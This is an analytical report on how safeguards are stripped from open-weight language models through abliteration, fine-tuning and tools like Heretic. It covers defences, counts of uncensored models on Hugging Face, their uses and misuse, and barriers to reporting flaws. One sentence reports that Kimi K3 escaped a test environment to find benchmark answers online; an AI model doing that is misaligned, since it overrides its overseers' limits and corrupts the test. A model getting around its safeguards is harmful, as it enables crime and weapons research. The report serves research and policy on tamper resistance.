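Researchers tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. For each combination of model and attack, they ran 40 trials with different settings and kept the most harmful result, as a persistent attacker would. They scored answers from 0 to 1 based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was.

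They also excluded any result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, by more than a tenth. Without this rule, the harm scores could be misleading. One attack made Qwen3-8B highly compliant but cut its exam score from 59% to 18%, and its answers might not have been very useful after that.

At least one attack worked on every model, with harm scores above 0.74 in all 21 cases. Ordinary models of 7 or 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. Even harmless fine-tuning weakened safeguards somewhat, so a hobbyist who only wants to improve a model's prose style may accidentally make it less safe.

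Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had already strengthened. The two best results among them were these:

- TAR, which rehearses tampering during training, lowered the worst harm score from 0.88 to about 0.76. But its exam score before any attack was about 18%, compared with 45% for the ordinary model. (Eight points of that loss came from answering in the wrong format.)
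- CRL, which changes how the model represents harmful material, kept its exam score and reduced the damage from harmless fine-tuning. Against deliberate attacks, its worst score was 0.87, practically the same as having no defence.

Hossain and colleagues then tested seven defences on three models. None withstood the full set of attacks without seriously reducing the model's abilities. Booster, another defence that simulates harmful training, did much better when they weakened the attack by shortening it and using very little harmful data. After they tuned Booster for this attack, the harm score on Qwen3-8B fell from 0.56 to 0.07. The score on a version of Llama 3 fell only to 0.41. A determined attacker has no reason to use the weaker attack, but this kind of defence might still help against mild or accidental tampering.

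Another way to compare defences is to count how many steps of harmful fine-tuning they survive. Casper and colleagues, cited by Hossain and colleagues, observe that defence papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while independent testers have found that the best defences last only several hundred. Breaking such a defence still takes more work than attacking an undefended model, but several hundred steps is not much for a hobbyist who fine-tunes models regularly.

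The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* presents the 21 models as leading ones, which is an exaggeration. They had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, and some were base models that hadn't been trained to follow instructions, so they refused few requests to begin with. Still, size doesn't seem to explain the result. In a smaller experiment, Hossain and colleagues got harm scores of 0.86 or more from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and 0.93 from a 70-billion-parameter Llama.

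Most of the attacks in this study came from academic papers, and researchers had shown by 2023 that a little fine-tuning could remove a model's refusals. Research on tamper resistance would have existed without hobbyists, but their tools made it more urgent by letting almost anyone carry out an attack that once needed some expertise.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

All of these defences try to protect a model's refusals. A developer can instead keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, so that someone who removes the refusals gains less. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that filtering the text used in a model's first round of training can build in safeguards that resist tampering. TamperBench didn't test this approach.

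Filtering has to be thorough to make much difference. For gpt-oss, OpenAI reused an earlier model's filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compares gpt-oss with OpenAI's o4-mini, whose biology data had not been reduced in this way. Once both models had stopped refusing, they did about equally well on biology tests, so the reduction had no substantial effect. Wallace and colleagues suggest that this might be mildly good news, since an attacker may not gain much by training the model on extra biology text.

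The Chinese company Moonshot tried something similar with hacking. In October 2026, it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model of about 3 trillion parameters, and said it had removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the company also removed cyberattack tasks from the later stage in which the model learns by practice, but kept the model's general programming skills.

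Moonshot had trained a comparable version without these cuts, which gives an unusually direct measure of what they achieved. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the results of Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
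| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts lowered the share of tasks the model solved from 90.5% to 81%, which doubled its failure rate. It still solved far more than its predecessor, probably because hacking draws on the same skills as ordinary programming, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid releasing open weights that would extend what AI can do in cyberattacks. DeepSeek's model was already available and solved 85.7%, so Moonshot could meet that aim while releasing a model that was still very good at hacking. The comparison also doesn't show how much of the lost ability someone could restore by fine-tuning the released weights on hacking material.

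Hobbyists don't appear to have prompted these decisions. Moonshot was already under scrutiny because Kimi K3 had escaped from a test environment in August to look up a benchmark's answers online. China proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools the week before the release, but Moonshot must have chosen its training data well before then. OpenAI's filters came from GPT-4o, a hosted model that nobody could download to remove its safeguards. Hobbyists do strengthen the case for filtering, because the more easily people can remove refusals, the less a developer can rely on them and the more it matters what the model learned in training.

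### Attacking a model before releasing it

Developers used to assess an open-weight model largely by checking how often it refused unsafe requests. That method tests the model as released, which may not be the version people use. Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous the model could become if others modified it.

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of a million dollars or more, but without the means to build a model like gpt-oss-120b from scratch. Playing this attacker, they first trained the model to stop refusing requests. With modest effort, they got its refusal rate close to zero without harming its scores on difficult science questions. They then trained it further in biology, using material from experts and teaching it to use a web browser, and in hacking, using competition problems.

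The biology results show that a model's refusals can hide what it is able to do. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it always refused. After the extra training, it did better than human experts, though it remained worse than them at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. OpenAI had judged its hosted o3 model to be below its threshold for high risk. The altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one biology test and lower on the rest. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran further tests and found the two models about level.

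The extra hacking practice did little to improve the model. Its score on professional-level competition problems rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and without hints it failed every exercise that involved attacking a simulated network. It mostly failed for reasons that weren't specific to hacking, such as using its time poorly or stopping too soon.

OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add only a little to what people could already do with open models. The comparison was fairly cautious, because Wallace and colleagues hadn't given the competing models the same harmful training and so underestimated what those models could do. However, they acknowledge that if every developer shows only that its model is slightly more dangerous than the last one, a series of small steps can still lead to a very dangerous model.

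Three outside reviewers checked the method and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 the reviewers considered most urgent. One recommendation led to a new test based on laboratory procedures that experts had written from their own work and that weren't available online.

This study contains the clearest acknowledgement of the uncensored-model scene by a major developer. Wallace and colleagues justify their imagined attacker partly by noting that many open models already had "uncensored" versions. One of their three examples is by Perplexity, an AI search company, so they weren't thinking only of amateurs. Alongside these examples, they cite a long line of academic work on disabling refusals. OpenAI also says it has long believed in testing modified models. The academic work would probably have been enough to justify the tests, but the uncensored models showed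 that people disable refusals in practice.

OpenAI's model card also reports tests with known jailbreaks. In every category, gpt-oss-120b avoided unsafe answers at least 97.9% of the time, about as often as o4-mini. The card doesn't identify who discovered the jailbreaks, which is probably typical. Once a jailbreak has passed from a forum into a collection and then into a standard test, a developer can use it without knowing who found it.

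### Why the old weights stay as they were

Training a safer version of a model does not change the copies people have already downloaded. OpenAI could protect all of ChatGPT's users from known jailbreaks in November 2023 because they all used the copy on its servers. LMSYS acknowledged the report by Shen and colleagues but could do nothing about copies of Vicuna that people had already downloaded. In the October 2026 experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, jailbreaks still worked on a version of Vicuna.

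OpenAI faces the same limit with gpt-oss. OpenAI can apply what it learns from jailbreaks to a later model, and companies that run gpt-oss for their own customers can fine-tune it to resist the jailbreaks they encounter. Neither measure changes a copy that its owner wants to keep as it is.

How much this matters depends on what people want from the old model. Kimi K3 is still available without Moonshot's cuts, but it solved only a third of the hacking tasks, so the newer model is the greater concern even after filtering. Because models are improving so fast, a safeguard in the next release can be worth more than a repair to the last one. It is worth much less against things that old models already do well, such as writing scam emails or deepfake scripts, because people can keep using a copy from before the repair.

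## How far do their findings circulate as models without safeguards?

Users can avoid a developer's new safeguards by keeping an old copy of the model or by downloading a copy whose safeguards somebody has already removed. A hobbyist who works out how to stop a model refusing can publish the altered weights, and the discovery then spreads without anyone reporting it. The corrections to Phi-4 helped only users who heard about them, whereas people who download an uncensored model are usually looking for one.

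### How many there are

The most recent count is in *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026). 10a Labs, an AI security company, searched Hugging Face for 55 terms, some of them in Chinese and Japanese, and went through everything that 15 prolific accounts had published. This turned up 17,727 repositories, the pages on which people share a model's files. GPT-5 then sorted them:

| Category | Repositories |
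|---|---|
| Original uncensored models | 3,471 |
| Compressed copies of uncensored models | 8,164 |
| Merges | 547 |
| Datasets | 178 |
| Irrelevant search results | 5,367 |

The count runs from January 2024 to early March 2026, and growth was fastest near the end. Hobbyists had been publishing about 89 originals a month before a tool that automatically removes safeguards came out in November 2025. Over the next four and a half months, they published about 338 a month, and the number of accounts that had produced at least one original rose from roughly 640 to 1,055.

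The tool probably doesn't explain the whole increase. It accounted for 54% of the originals in early 2026. People apparently made the rest, about 155 a month, in other ways, and that is still well above the old rate. Some of them may have used the tool without mentioning it, since a fifth of all originals included no indication of how they were made.

No human checked GPT-5's sorting, and 10a Labs didn't measure its error rate. 10a Labs counted repositories, so the same weights can appear in the total many times. It also didn't run the models to test whether they comply with harmful requests.

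### Why the counts disagree

Other counts give quite different totals. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, also searched Hugging Face for telltale words. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, traced how models and datasets descend from one another. Two news reports give the number of models with particular labels: an NPR story carried by Michigan Public, and Stokel-Walker's *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026).

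| Source | Date of count | What it included | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | Models without safeguards, including some that never had any | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Text models that matched terms such as "uncensored" or "roleplay" | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Originals, copies, merges and datasets published since January 2024 | 12,360 |
| Michigan Public | May 2026 | "Abliterated" models | over 6,000 |
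| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models with any of three labels | over 6,500 |

The biggest difference is in what counts as uncensored. Lin and colleagues count any model that lacks safeguards. Their most downloaded example, with almost 20 million downloads, is an early model that the French company Mistral AI released without safeguards, so no hobbyist had to remove any. Sokhansanj's count can include a model that someone has trained to write better dialogue, because the search terms match a mention of roleplay on its page, even if the model refuses as often as the one it came from.

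Keyword searches also miss uncensored models whose makers don't advertise them as such. Lin and colleagues give the example of a model whose page didn't mention safeguards but listed a training dataset known to contain harmful material. They trained a neural network to identify uncensored models using this kind of lineage information. It correctly classified 98.9% of models whose status they already knew, compared with 74.2% for a plain keyword search. Those models had informative pages, so the network may do worse on models with less informative ones. However, when the researchers ran 84 of the models it had identified as uncensored, they judged that all of them were.

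Compressed copies inflate every total. Without its 8,647 compressed models, the count by Lin and colleagues falls to 2,951. Its closeness to the 3,471 originals that 10a Labs found is partly coincidence. At 89 new originals a month, 10a Labs would have reached only about 1,600 by July 2025. Lin and colleagues got a higher figure for that date because they also included merges, models from before 2024 and models that never had safeguards.

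The journalists' figures are probably the least comparable, because neither report explains how it treated copies. Michigan Public's figure is still useful for measuring growth, since Hugging Face listed only about 600 abliterated models in 2024.

The 8,608 uncensored models that Sokhansanj found made up only about 0.4% of the more than two million models on Hugging Face in September 2025. Together they had 43.1 million recorded downloads, not much more than the 38.4 million for one popular model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Download counts don't measure how many people use uncensored models, because one person may download the same file several times and then share it with friends.

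### Do uncensored models really comply?

Sokhansanj tested 20 of the modified models and five unmodified ones with 50 unsafe requests each. An AI system drafted the requests and Sokhansanj edited them. Sokhansanj avoided the standard safety tests in case the models' makers had trained on them. GPT-5 judged the answers, and its judgments of whether the model had complied matched Sokhansanj's own in 99.7% of a sample of 300.

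The modified models complied with 80.0% of the requests on average, compared with 19.2% for the unmodified ones. (10a Labs gives a figure of 74.1%, citing an earlier preprint of the study.) For directly harmful instructions, such as writing a phishing script, average compliance rose from practically zero to more than 75%. Larger models weren't consistently more compliant than smaller ones. Only about 3% of the modified models' responses were errors or nonsense.

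This is good evidence that the label is usually informative, but the 80% figure doesn't measure danger. The requests included one for a poem praising Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty, which would break Chinese rules on AI but worry very few people elsewhere. Sokhansanj counted partial as well as full compliance, and didn't test whether the answers would have worked. The selection also favoured large, recent models, while the most common size in the collection was about 8 billion parameters.

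Lin and colleagues compared some uncensored models with the models they were based on. They used 55 harmful requests and counted every answer that didn't contain a known refusal phrase.

| How the maker produced the model | Starting models complied | Resulting models complied |
|---|---|---|
| Training or fine-tuning | 20.6% | 77.6% |
| Abliteration | 12.5% | 68.0% |
| Merging | 62.5% | 65.8% |
| Compression | 71.9% | 68.1% |

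The translation jailbreak showed that counting refusal phrases is unreliable, but two AI judges reached similar results. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave uncensored models an average harm score of about 4.2 and safeguarded ones less than 2. The uncensored models answered 89% of requests about malware but only 40% of requests for adult content, which is what many of their users want most.

Uncensored models can spread through people who don't know how they were made. Compressing one preserves nearly all of its tendency to comply, as the last row of the table shows.

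### More than nine copies of each original

The clearest example of copying in the 10a Labs data is a producer who had published 192 uncensored models. Other people had made about 1,800 compressed copies of them, which would remain available even if Hugging Face deleted the originals.

This producer is unusually popular. The other 3,279 originals had fewer than two copies each on average, and some presumably had none. Deletion might therefore make an obscure uncensored model hard to find, but it would have very little effect on a popular one.

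Copying doesn't depend on an organised effort. 10a Labs identified at least 1,055 producers and 1,011 repackagers, and only 24% of the producers also repackaged models. The two groups showed no sign of coordinating. A repackager can convert a public model, and the largest runs a public request system with about 3,000 discussions. Most producers (61%) had published only one uncensored model, so many may have tried this once and moved on while others kept spreading the result.

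Repackaging is much more concentrated than production. Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies, and one of the three describes itself as part of another's team. Uncensored models made up only 6% of that account's huge output, so it may be converting almost every model that appears. 10a Labs argues that action against a few repackagers would affect the supply more than action against producers.

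The arithmetic is correct, but removing those three accounts might not have a lasting effect. About 3,960 compressed copies and all the originals would remain, and other people know how to quantize a model. Sokhansanj reports that one formerly prolific repackager had already become less active by October 2025. Uploads of uncensored models still peaked at between 879 and 1,077 a month in early 2026.

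One of the three accounts has disappeared from Hugging Face since 10a Labs collected its data, along with the 936 compressed copies it had published. 10a Labs doesn't say who removed the account. It says copies survive elsewhere, which is likely, but it doesn't count them. Checking how many of those 936 models people can still get would be a much better test of persistence than the average number of copies.

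It's also unclear how much people use the compressed copies. Sokhansanj found that they made up 47.5% of the repositories but only 10.1% of downloads, and concluded that most people preferred uncompressed models. The 10.1% figure looks too low, because Sokhansanj's own data show that the account 10a Labs lists as the largest repackager received 21.5% of all recorded downloads. The compression analysis relied on labels and left out about a third of the repositories, which may explain the discrepancy.

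Lin and colleagues found that a third of the uncensored models they had identified on Hugging Face had also spread to five other hosting platforms. Hugging Face's decisions do not affect those copies.

### Losing safeguards by accident

Some hobbyists weaken a model's safeguards without meaning to. In *Accidental Vulnerability*, Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on six datasets, only two of which were deliberately harmful, and attacked each resulting model with three automated jailbreak methods.

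| Training data | Average share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 18.8% |
| Electrical engineering | 20.0% |
| General instructions | 20.4% |
| Law | 21.7% |
| Cybersecurity | 21.7% |
| First harmful dataset | 42.5% |
| Second harmful dataset | 61.7% |

The harmful datasets made a large difference, but the effect of the harmless ones is much less certain. The published percentages fit a test with 80 requests for each jailbreak method, or 240 attempts in all. In that case, 45 attacks worked on the original model and between 48 and 52 on each model with harmless training, a difference that could easily be chance. The effect may well be real, since the rate rose with all four harmless datasets and Hossain and colleagues also found some weakening in their tampering experiments. But a hobbyist who fine-tunes a model on engineering questions probably isn't creating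 anything like an uncensored model.

Roleplay fine-tunes may be a harder case, because violent or explicit fiction falls between an engineering manual and instructions for crime. Pandey and colleagues didn't test them. Lin and colleagues found 28 datasets with harmful content that people had copied from sites including Reddit and roleplay forums. A fine-tuner who wants livelier villains could use such a dataset and get a model that is also more likely to help with a real crime.

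Merging creates a similar risk. In one merge that Lin and colleagues tested, the two parent models answered 85% and 47% of the harmful requests, and the merged model answered 58%. A hobbyist who chose the first parent for its writing would also have got some of its compliance with harmful requests. The merged model's page might not mention safeguards, in which case a count based on labels would miss it.

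### What people use them for

Nobody has good figures on what people ask uncensored models to do. The evidence comes from the purposes that makers advertise, the software that developers build, and a few anecdotes.

Fiction and sex are the most commonly advertised purposes. Lin and colleagues searched the descriptions of the 11,598 models in their study and found that 3,446 mentioned erotic roleplay, 2,369 explicit storytelling, 807 unrestricted programming and 413 offensive cybersecurity. (One model can have several purposes.) The researchers describe all of these purposes as malicious, which seems too broad. An adult who writes an explicit story at home isn't committing a cybercrime, and a security tester may have permission to attack a system.

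Roleplay can still involve serious harm. Lin and colleagues describe a paid service, built on uncensored models, that had more than 14,000 active users and reportedly hosted scenarios involving the sexual abuse of children. The service banned these scenarios and began removing them, but some users disguised new ones to get past the rules.

10a Labs found 1,643 software projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, that used or recommended an uncensored model. About 37% were chatbots, 16% were cybersecurity tools and another 16% processed documents. Ninety-two projects were for erotic roleplay or storytelling, and nine were dedicated to generating malware.

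The study classified 411 of the 1,643 projects (25%) as explicitly malicious. Lin and colleagues had earlier looked at 229 projects of the same kind and judged only 14 (6%) to be malicious. All 14 were for erotic roleplay or storytelling, and the researchers thought most of the 229 had benign purposes.

The difference may reflect a change in what people were building, but the methods differ too. Two security professionals read the projects for Lin and colleagues and had to agree before they included one. 10a Labs relied on an AI classifier. Its definition of malicious covered hacking, fraud and malware, but also "content that specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails", which could take in a good deal of fiction. It called all the other projects ambiguous, so a program that summarises a person's own documents would be ambiguous if its author had chosen an uncensored model for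 it. The 25% is therefore a rough figure, and it describes projects rather than how often people use them. The 1,643 projects had about 11,600 stars between them, or seven each. (Stars are GitHub's version of a like.)

Ease of installation seems to affect developers more than the number of models available. Thirty percent of the projects used a single family of uncensored models, which a popular program offers by default. The number of new projects also began to rise in mid-2025, several months before the automated tool caused the jump in new models.

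Security professionals have legitimate reasons to want a model that doesn't refuse. For example, a tester may be unable to reproduce an attack using a model that refuses every question about malware. Noam Schwartz, head of the AI security company Alice, told NPR that uncensored models can help with cybersecurity research and catching bad actors. Samuel Hunter, a counterterrorism researcher, suggested that police could use them to simulate terrorist attacks. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, worries about how freely people can get these models but accepts that they help defenders investigate vulnerabilities, according to 何 (2026), in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*.

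Criminals are also interested in uncensored models. Lin and colleagues searched three underground forums and found 32 listings that mentioned them. Twenty advertised applications, and in the other twelve, experienced users explained how to build a private alternative to the criminal chatbots on sale. At least one of those chatbots, WormGPT, was claimed to run on GPT-J-6B, an old model that never had safeguards for hobbyists to remove.

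Michigan Public gives two more recent examples. On a cybercrime forum, one member recommended the automated tool to another who wanted help with scam calls. In a chat room for supporters of Islamic State, a person claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building in the United States. That claim shows interest in using such models for terrorism, but not whether the person was serious, whether the answer was correct, or whether a search engine would have given the same help.

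Hunter was more worried about encouragement than about information. He described abliterated models responding enthusiastically to a plan to build a bomb, and imagined how this might affect someone with no one else to talk to. A test that only counts refusals would not distinguish a model that answers reluctantly from one that encourages the user.

### What hosts remove

Hugging Face's content policy bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. But a model without refusals isn't necessarily designed for any of these purposes, so applying the policy takes a lot of judgement.

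Hugging Face has sometimes acted against such models. In early October 2026, it took down a version of GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, whose name indicated that it was meant for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker found that the same account still offered another abliterated version of GLM-5.3. Users had to accept conditions before downloading it, and its maker claimed that it refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. A different account offered a version "built for offensive cybersecurity" and said that the model had produced working ransomware in tests. Hugging Face didn't answer questions about why it had removed one model and left the others up.

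The removed model and the surviving one from the same account may have differed mainly in how their maker described them. If so, makers learn from such removals to choose blander names, which would make future counts less reliable because researchers find many of these models by name.

Hugging Face mostly acts when users complain, according to Lin and colleagues. About 16.5% of the uncensored models in their study carried a "not for all audiences" label. They interpret the label as a sign that the site had identified a policy breach, but the labelled models were still available at the time of the study.

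Malware gets a firmer response. On 27 November 2026, an outside researcher who had scanned all 3.27 million public repositories on Hugging Face publicly reported five that could infect the user's own computer. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) describes the largest campaign as two "uncensored" models with a hidden program that would give an attacker remote access. People had downloaded the five models 2,428 times before Hugging Face disabled them, and one copy was still available from another site. Five out of millions is a tiny share, but people who want uncensored models have to trust anonymous uploaders more than most users do. Because the fault was clear, Hugging Face could act without deciding what users should be allowed to ask.

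Woodward argues that more should be done about uncensored models because, although determined criminals can remove safeguards themselves, offering the result to everyone is different. People disagree about whether hosts should delete such models. Deleting them would mostly affect people who lack the skill or patience to remove safeguards themselves, and the automated tool has made that group smaller. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote the tool, told NPR that he was working to keep it available in case hosts began deleting abliterated models. As long as people can get both the tool and the official weights, they can recreate many of the deleted models.

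### Resale and private archives

Companies also sell access to uncensored models that draw on hobbyist work, and hobbyists have copied at least one of these models. Venice.ai commissioned one from the creator of a popular hobbyist family of models and says the model refuses only 2.2% of requests. 10a Labs counted 73 copies of that model made by volunteers, and 77 GitHub projects that used either the model or Venice's service, including at least one imitation of WormGPT. Venice also sells access to a model that someone altered with the automated tool.

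Lin and colleagues identified 52 websites that ran on uncensored models, and 25 of them were using at least one model commercially against the terms of its licence. Such services were still a small part of the market for hosted models. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among the 529 on OpenRouter, a large service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Selling access to these models has one safety advantage, since the seller can monitor what customers do.

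Some people are preparing for hosts to remove more models. LibreAGI, which drew attention in November 2026, is a members-only site where people store open-weight models on their own computers and share them with one another. Members earn the most credit for keeping a model that nobody else has. Alvy (2026), in *LibreAGI, el arca de Noé de los modelos de inteligencia artificial*, welcomed the site as a Noah's ark for models that might otherwise disappear.

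In *LibreAGI*, Park (2026) examined the site's public catalogue on 30 November. It listed 33 models, 23 of them abliterated, and the files matched the originals on Hugging Face. If the site closed, someone else could use the catalogue to reconnect the people who held copies. Park couldn't find out who ran the site.

None of the models was in obvious danger of deletion when Park looked. All 30 repositories that the catalogue cited as sources were still publicly downloadable from Hugging Face. The catalogue also listed only 33 models, compared with thousands in the other counts, and Park couldn't see whether members were actually sharing them. But the whole catalogue came to about 936 gigabytes, which would fit on one ordinary hard drive. One person with a few of these drives could keep a sizeable collection of uncensored models even if the hosts deleted them.

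## What stands between a finding and a report to the developer?

Hobbyists have to believe that a finding is a fault before they report it, and many don't think it is a fault that refusals are easy to remove. People who store abliterated models on LibreAGI, for example, value these models for not refusing requests, so they are unlikely to complain to a developer that somebody removed the refusals.

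### The dispute over removing refusals

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote the automated removal tool Heretic, calls safety training "censorship". He told Stokel-Walker that Heretic only "turns a model into an answering machine". In an NPR interview carried by Michigan Public, he compared AI models to search engines and said that criminals use them because they are tools. He also objected that a very small group of companies decides what is acceptable. He argued that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, this will "lock in power structure forever".

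Weidmann's point about power is his strongest, since a company can use its own models without the refusals it imposes on customers. But removing refusals from published weights solves only part of that problem, because it doesn't give anyone the companies' best models or the computers to run them. The *International AI Safety Report* put open-weight models less than a year behind the best, so Weidmann could reply that an unrestricted one is still much better than none.

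His comparison with search engines is weaker, because a search engine finds what other people have published, while a model can write something new for the user's purpose. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, wrote working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts when Anthropic tested it, according to Stokel-Walker.

Some evidence suggests that removing a model's refusals also changes its other behavior. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, tested models from several families on 21,600 decisions under uncertainty and concluded that removing refusals affected how they made decisions. People who like uncensored models have good reason to care about this, but they would probably complain to the removal tool's author rather than to the model's developer.

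Critics of removal mostly point to misuse. After House members watched a demonstration of abliterated models in April 2026, Representative Andy Ogles said that people could use such models to "destroy lives and build weapons of mass destruction". *AI's 'Abliteration' Problem Is Bigger Than China* (Wright, 2026) describes more detailed evidence that Anthropic offered in September. GLM-5.3 had scored about 90% on three public tests of whether a model refuses dangerous requests. After Anthropic abliterated it, its scores fell to 3%, 2% and 12%, with no significant loss of ability. Anthropic thought that both governments and other groups would likely use models like this to cause real harm.

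Defenders of removal can reply that an answer to a test question isn't necessarily useful to a criminal, and that Anthropic competes with Z.ai. They can add that hosted models get misused too. Earlier in September, Anthropic reported several attempts to use its own model, Claude, to develop biological weapons or software for conventional weapons. But Anthropic could detect those attempts, which it couldn't have done if the model had been running locally.

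Andy Arditi, whose research made abliteration possible, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn". In 2024, he and his colleagues found that a small part of a model's internals could determine whether it refused a request. They acknowledged in their paper that this made it slightly easier to defeat the safeguards of open-weight models. But they argued that the risk hadn't changed much, because people could already remove the safeguards by fine-tuning, and that policymakers needed to know how fragile the safeguards were.

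The argument that little had changed was more convincing in 2024. Noam Schwartz of Alice told NPR that removing safeguards used to take a senior data scientist, but now anyone with a $400 laptop can do it. The models have also become far more capable.

The argument about fragility has held up better. In *On Heretic and the Fragile Morality of LLMs*, Engberson argues that tools like Heretic reveal how brittle the models' morality already was, rather than making safe models dangerous. He works for the consultancy Rearc, which used the method to build a tool for detecting vulnerabilities. His argument is a good defence of the research and of some uses of Heretic, but a poor one of publishing thousands of uncensored models, because the first few had already shown how fragile the safeguards were.

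Much of the disagreement arises because models refuse such varied requests. A novelist who wants a gory scene has a reasonable complaint, while few people would defend a stranger's right to working ransomware. But a tool that removes refusals in general helps both of them. Someone thinking of the novelist will see the refusal as the flaw and its removal as the fix, and so see nothing left to report.

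### Reports that nobody can act on

A hobbyist who does regard a weak safeguard as a flaw may still doubt that reporting it would help. Weidmann told the *Financial Times* that he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release, according to the law firm Akerman. Even a report sent that day would not have changed the copies that people had already downloaded.

A developer could still use the report to improve the next model, and doing so may now take less computation. *LLM Security Tool Blocks 85% of Abliteration Attacks* (Voss, 2026) describes a defence from Carnegie Mellon University called Decoy Direction Optimization. It edits the finished weights, which the researchers found took 30 to 450 times less computation than defences that developers have to train into a model. On Llama 3, it cut the success rate of a standard abliteration attack from 85% to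 1.8%. Heretic's success rate fell less, from 88.7% to 18%.

Strengthening a model after its release would do little, because anyone who wants to remove its safeguards can use the old copy. The defence might help more if the developer applied it to a new model before release.

Reports would be most useful before the weights are released, but hobbyists usually can't test a model until afterwards. Lee and colleagues recommend that developers make new models work with the community's tools from the first day, so that volunteers spend less time on remedial maintenance. That generally requires giving tool builders some information or files in advance. A developer could also give a few experienced hobbyists early access and ask them to look for faults in the model's behaviour while the developer can still change the weights for everyone.

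### Finding someone to tell

Software security flaws have an established reporting route. Companies publish an address for reports, and public databases give each flaw a number, as they did for the one Wiz found in Ollama. It is less obvious where to report that a model flatters delusional users or helps with a crime after enough persuasion. Some developers provide a route, such as the form for reporting risky output in Meta's use policy for Llama 4. But many open-weight models come with only a discussion page on Hugging Face, where reports about behaviour are mixed in with questions about memory and speed. Nobody from Google appears to have answered the detailed reports about Gemma 4's template and its trouble with compression.

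Public attention can get a response from a developer. In September 2026, Moonshot began an internal investigation after outside security researchers found that jailbreaks could get two of its Kimi models to give instructions for making biological weapons and planning assassinations. Wright, citing the BBC, doesn't give the outcome. The researchers were professionals whose findings made international news, and few forum users could expect that kind of coverage.

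A public discussion page is also the wrong place to report the most dangerous findings. A useful report has to explain how to reproduce the failure, and anyone who reads the page could then reproduce it. A finder who has no private way to contact the developer must either publish a working method or leave out the steps the developer needs.

### Licences and the law

Reporting a flaw can mean admitting to a breach of the licence. Llama 4's use rules, as reproduced in the licence collection ScanCode LicenseDB, forbid interacting with outside tools "designed to generate unlawful content" and deliberately removing the model's safety measures. They make no clear exception for honest testing, so someone who reports a successful jailbreak through Meta's form may be giving Meta evidence against themselves.

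Meta seems more interested in people who distribute altered models than in people who test them. In May 2026, a firm representing Meta emailed the Heretic project a legal notice. AI-RADAR's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response* recounts that the project then removed its altered versions of Llama from every site it controlled. The project's sarcastic statement described Llama as one of the 200 best language models, behind 168 models from 23 competitors.

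The notice didn't stop the project from distributing Heretic itself. According to Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc*, the project set up a copy of its code in Germany, planned others, and began working to keep its altered models available without relying on any one host. The dispute made it harder for Meta to influence what the project did next. Neither account identifies the licence term Meta relied on, so a hobbyist who reads about the case can't tell whether private testing would have been safe. That uncertainty may have discouraged people who only wanted to report a problem.

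This risk is getting smaller. Meta's newer Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model, uses the standard Apache 2.0 licence, which Willison considers an improvement on "the janky Llama licenses of old". Apache 2.0 lets people modify a model and publish the result, and has no list of forbidden uses.

Criminal law still applies even if a model's licence allows the testing. When the *Financial Times* tested models modified with Heretic, one produced child exploitation content, according to Akerman. In many countries, a hobbyist who deliberately reproduced that failure and saved the output as evidence could be committing a serious crime. The safest course is to stop, keep no such material, and report only that the model appears able to produce it, but a developer will have trouble investigating such a vague report.

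### What a finder gains

A hobbyist who publishes an uncensored model gets downloads, thanks and sometimes work, while a private report might get a polite acknowledgement. Lee and colleagues mention a theory by the economist Eric von Hippel that helps to explain why publishing works so well. He argued that users can innovate without a manufacturer when they have strong reasons to solve their own problem, reveal their solutions freely, and can spread them cheaply. None of these conditions involves the developer, and all three hold for a hobbyist who is tired of refusals.

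People can now also make money by removing refusals. The start-up Abliteration AI sells access to models without refusals, a business that heise online's *Abliteration AI verdient Geld mit enthemmten KI-Modellen* (2026) describes as useful to security teams but open to misuse. A subscription costs $20 a month, according to Mills's *AI Safety Removal Service Sells for $20 a Month* (2026). Someone who discovers a more thorough way to remove refusals could sell it to such a company or start a rival.

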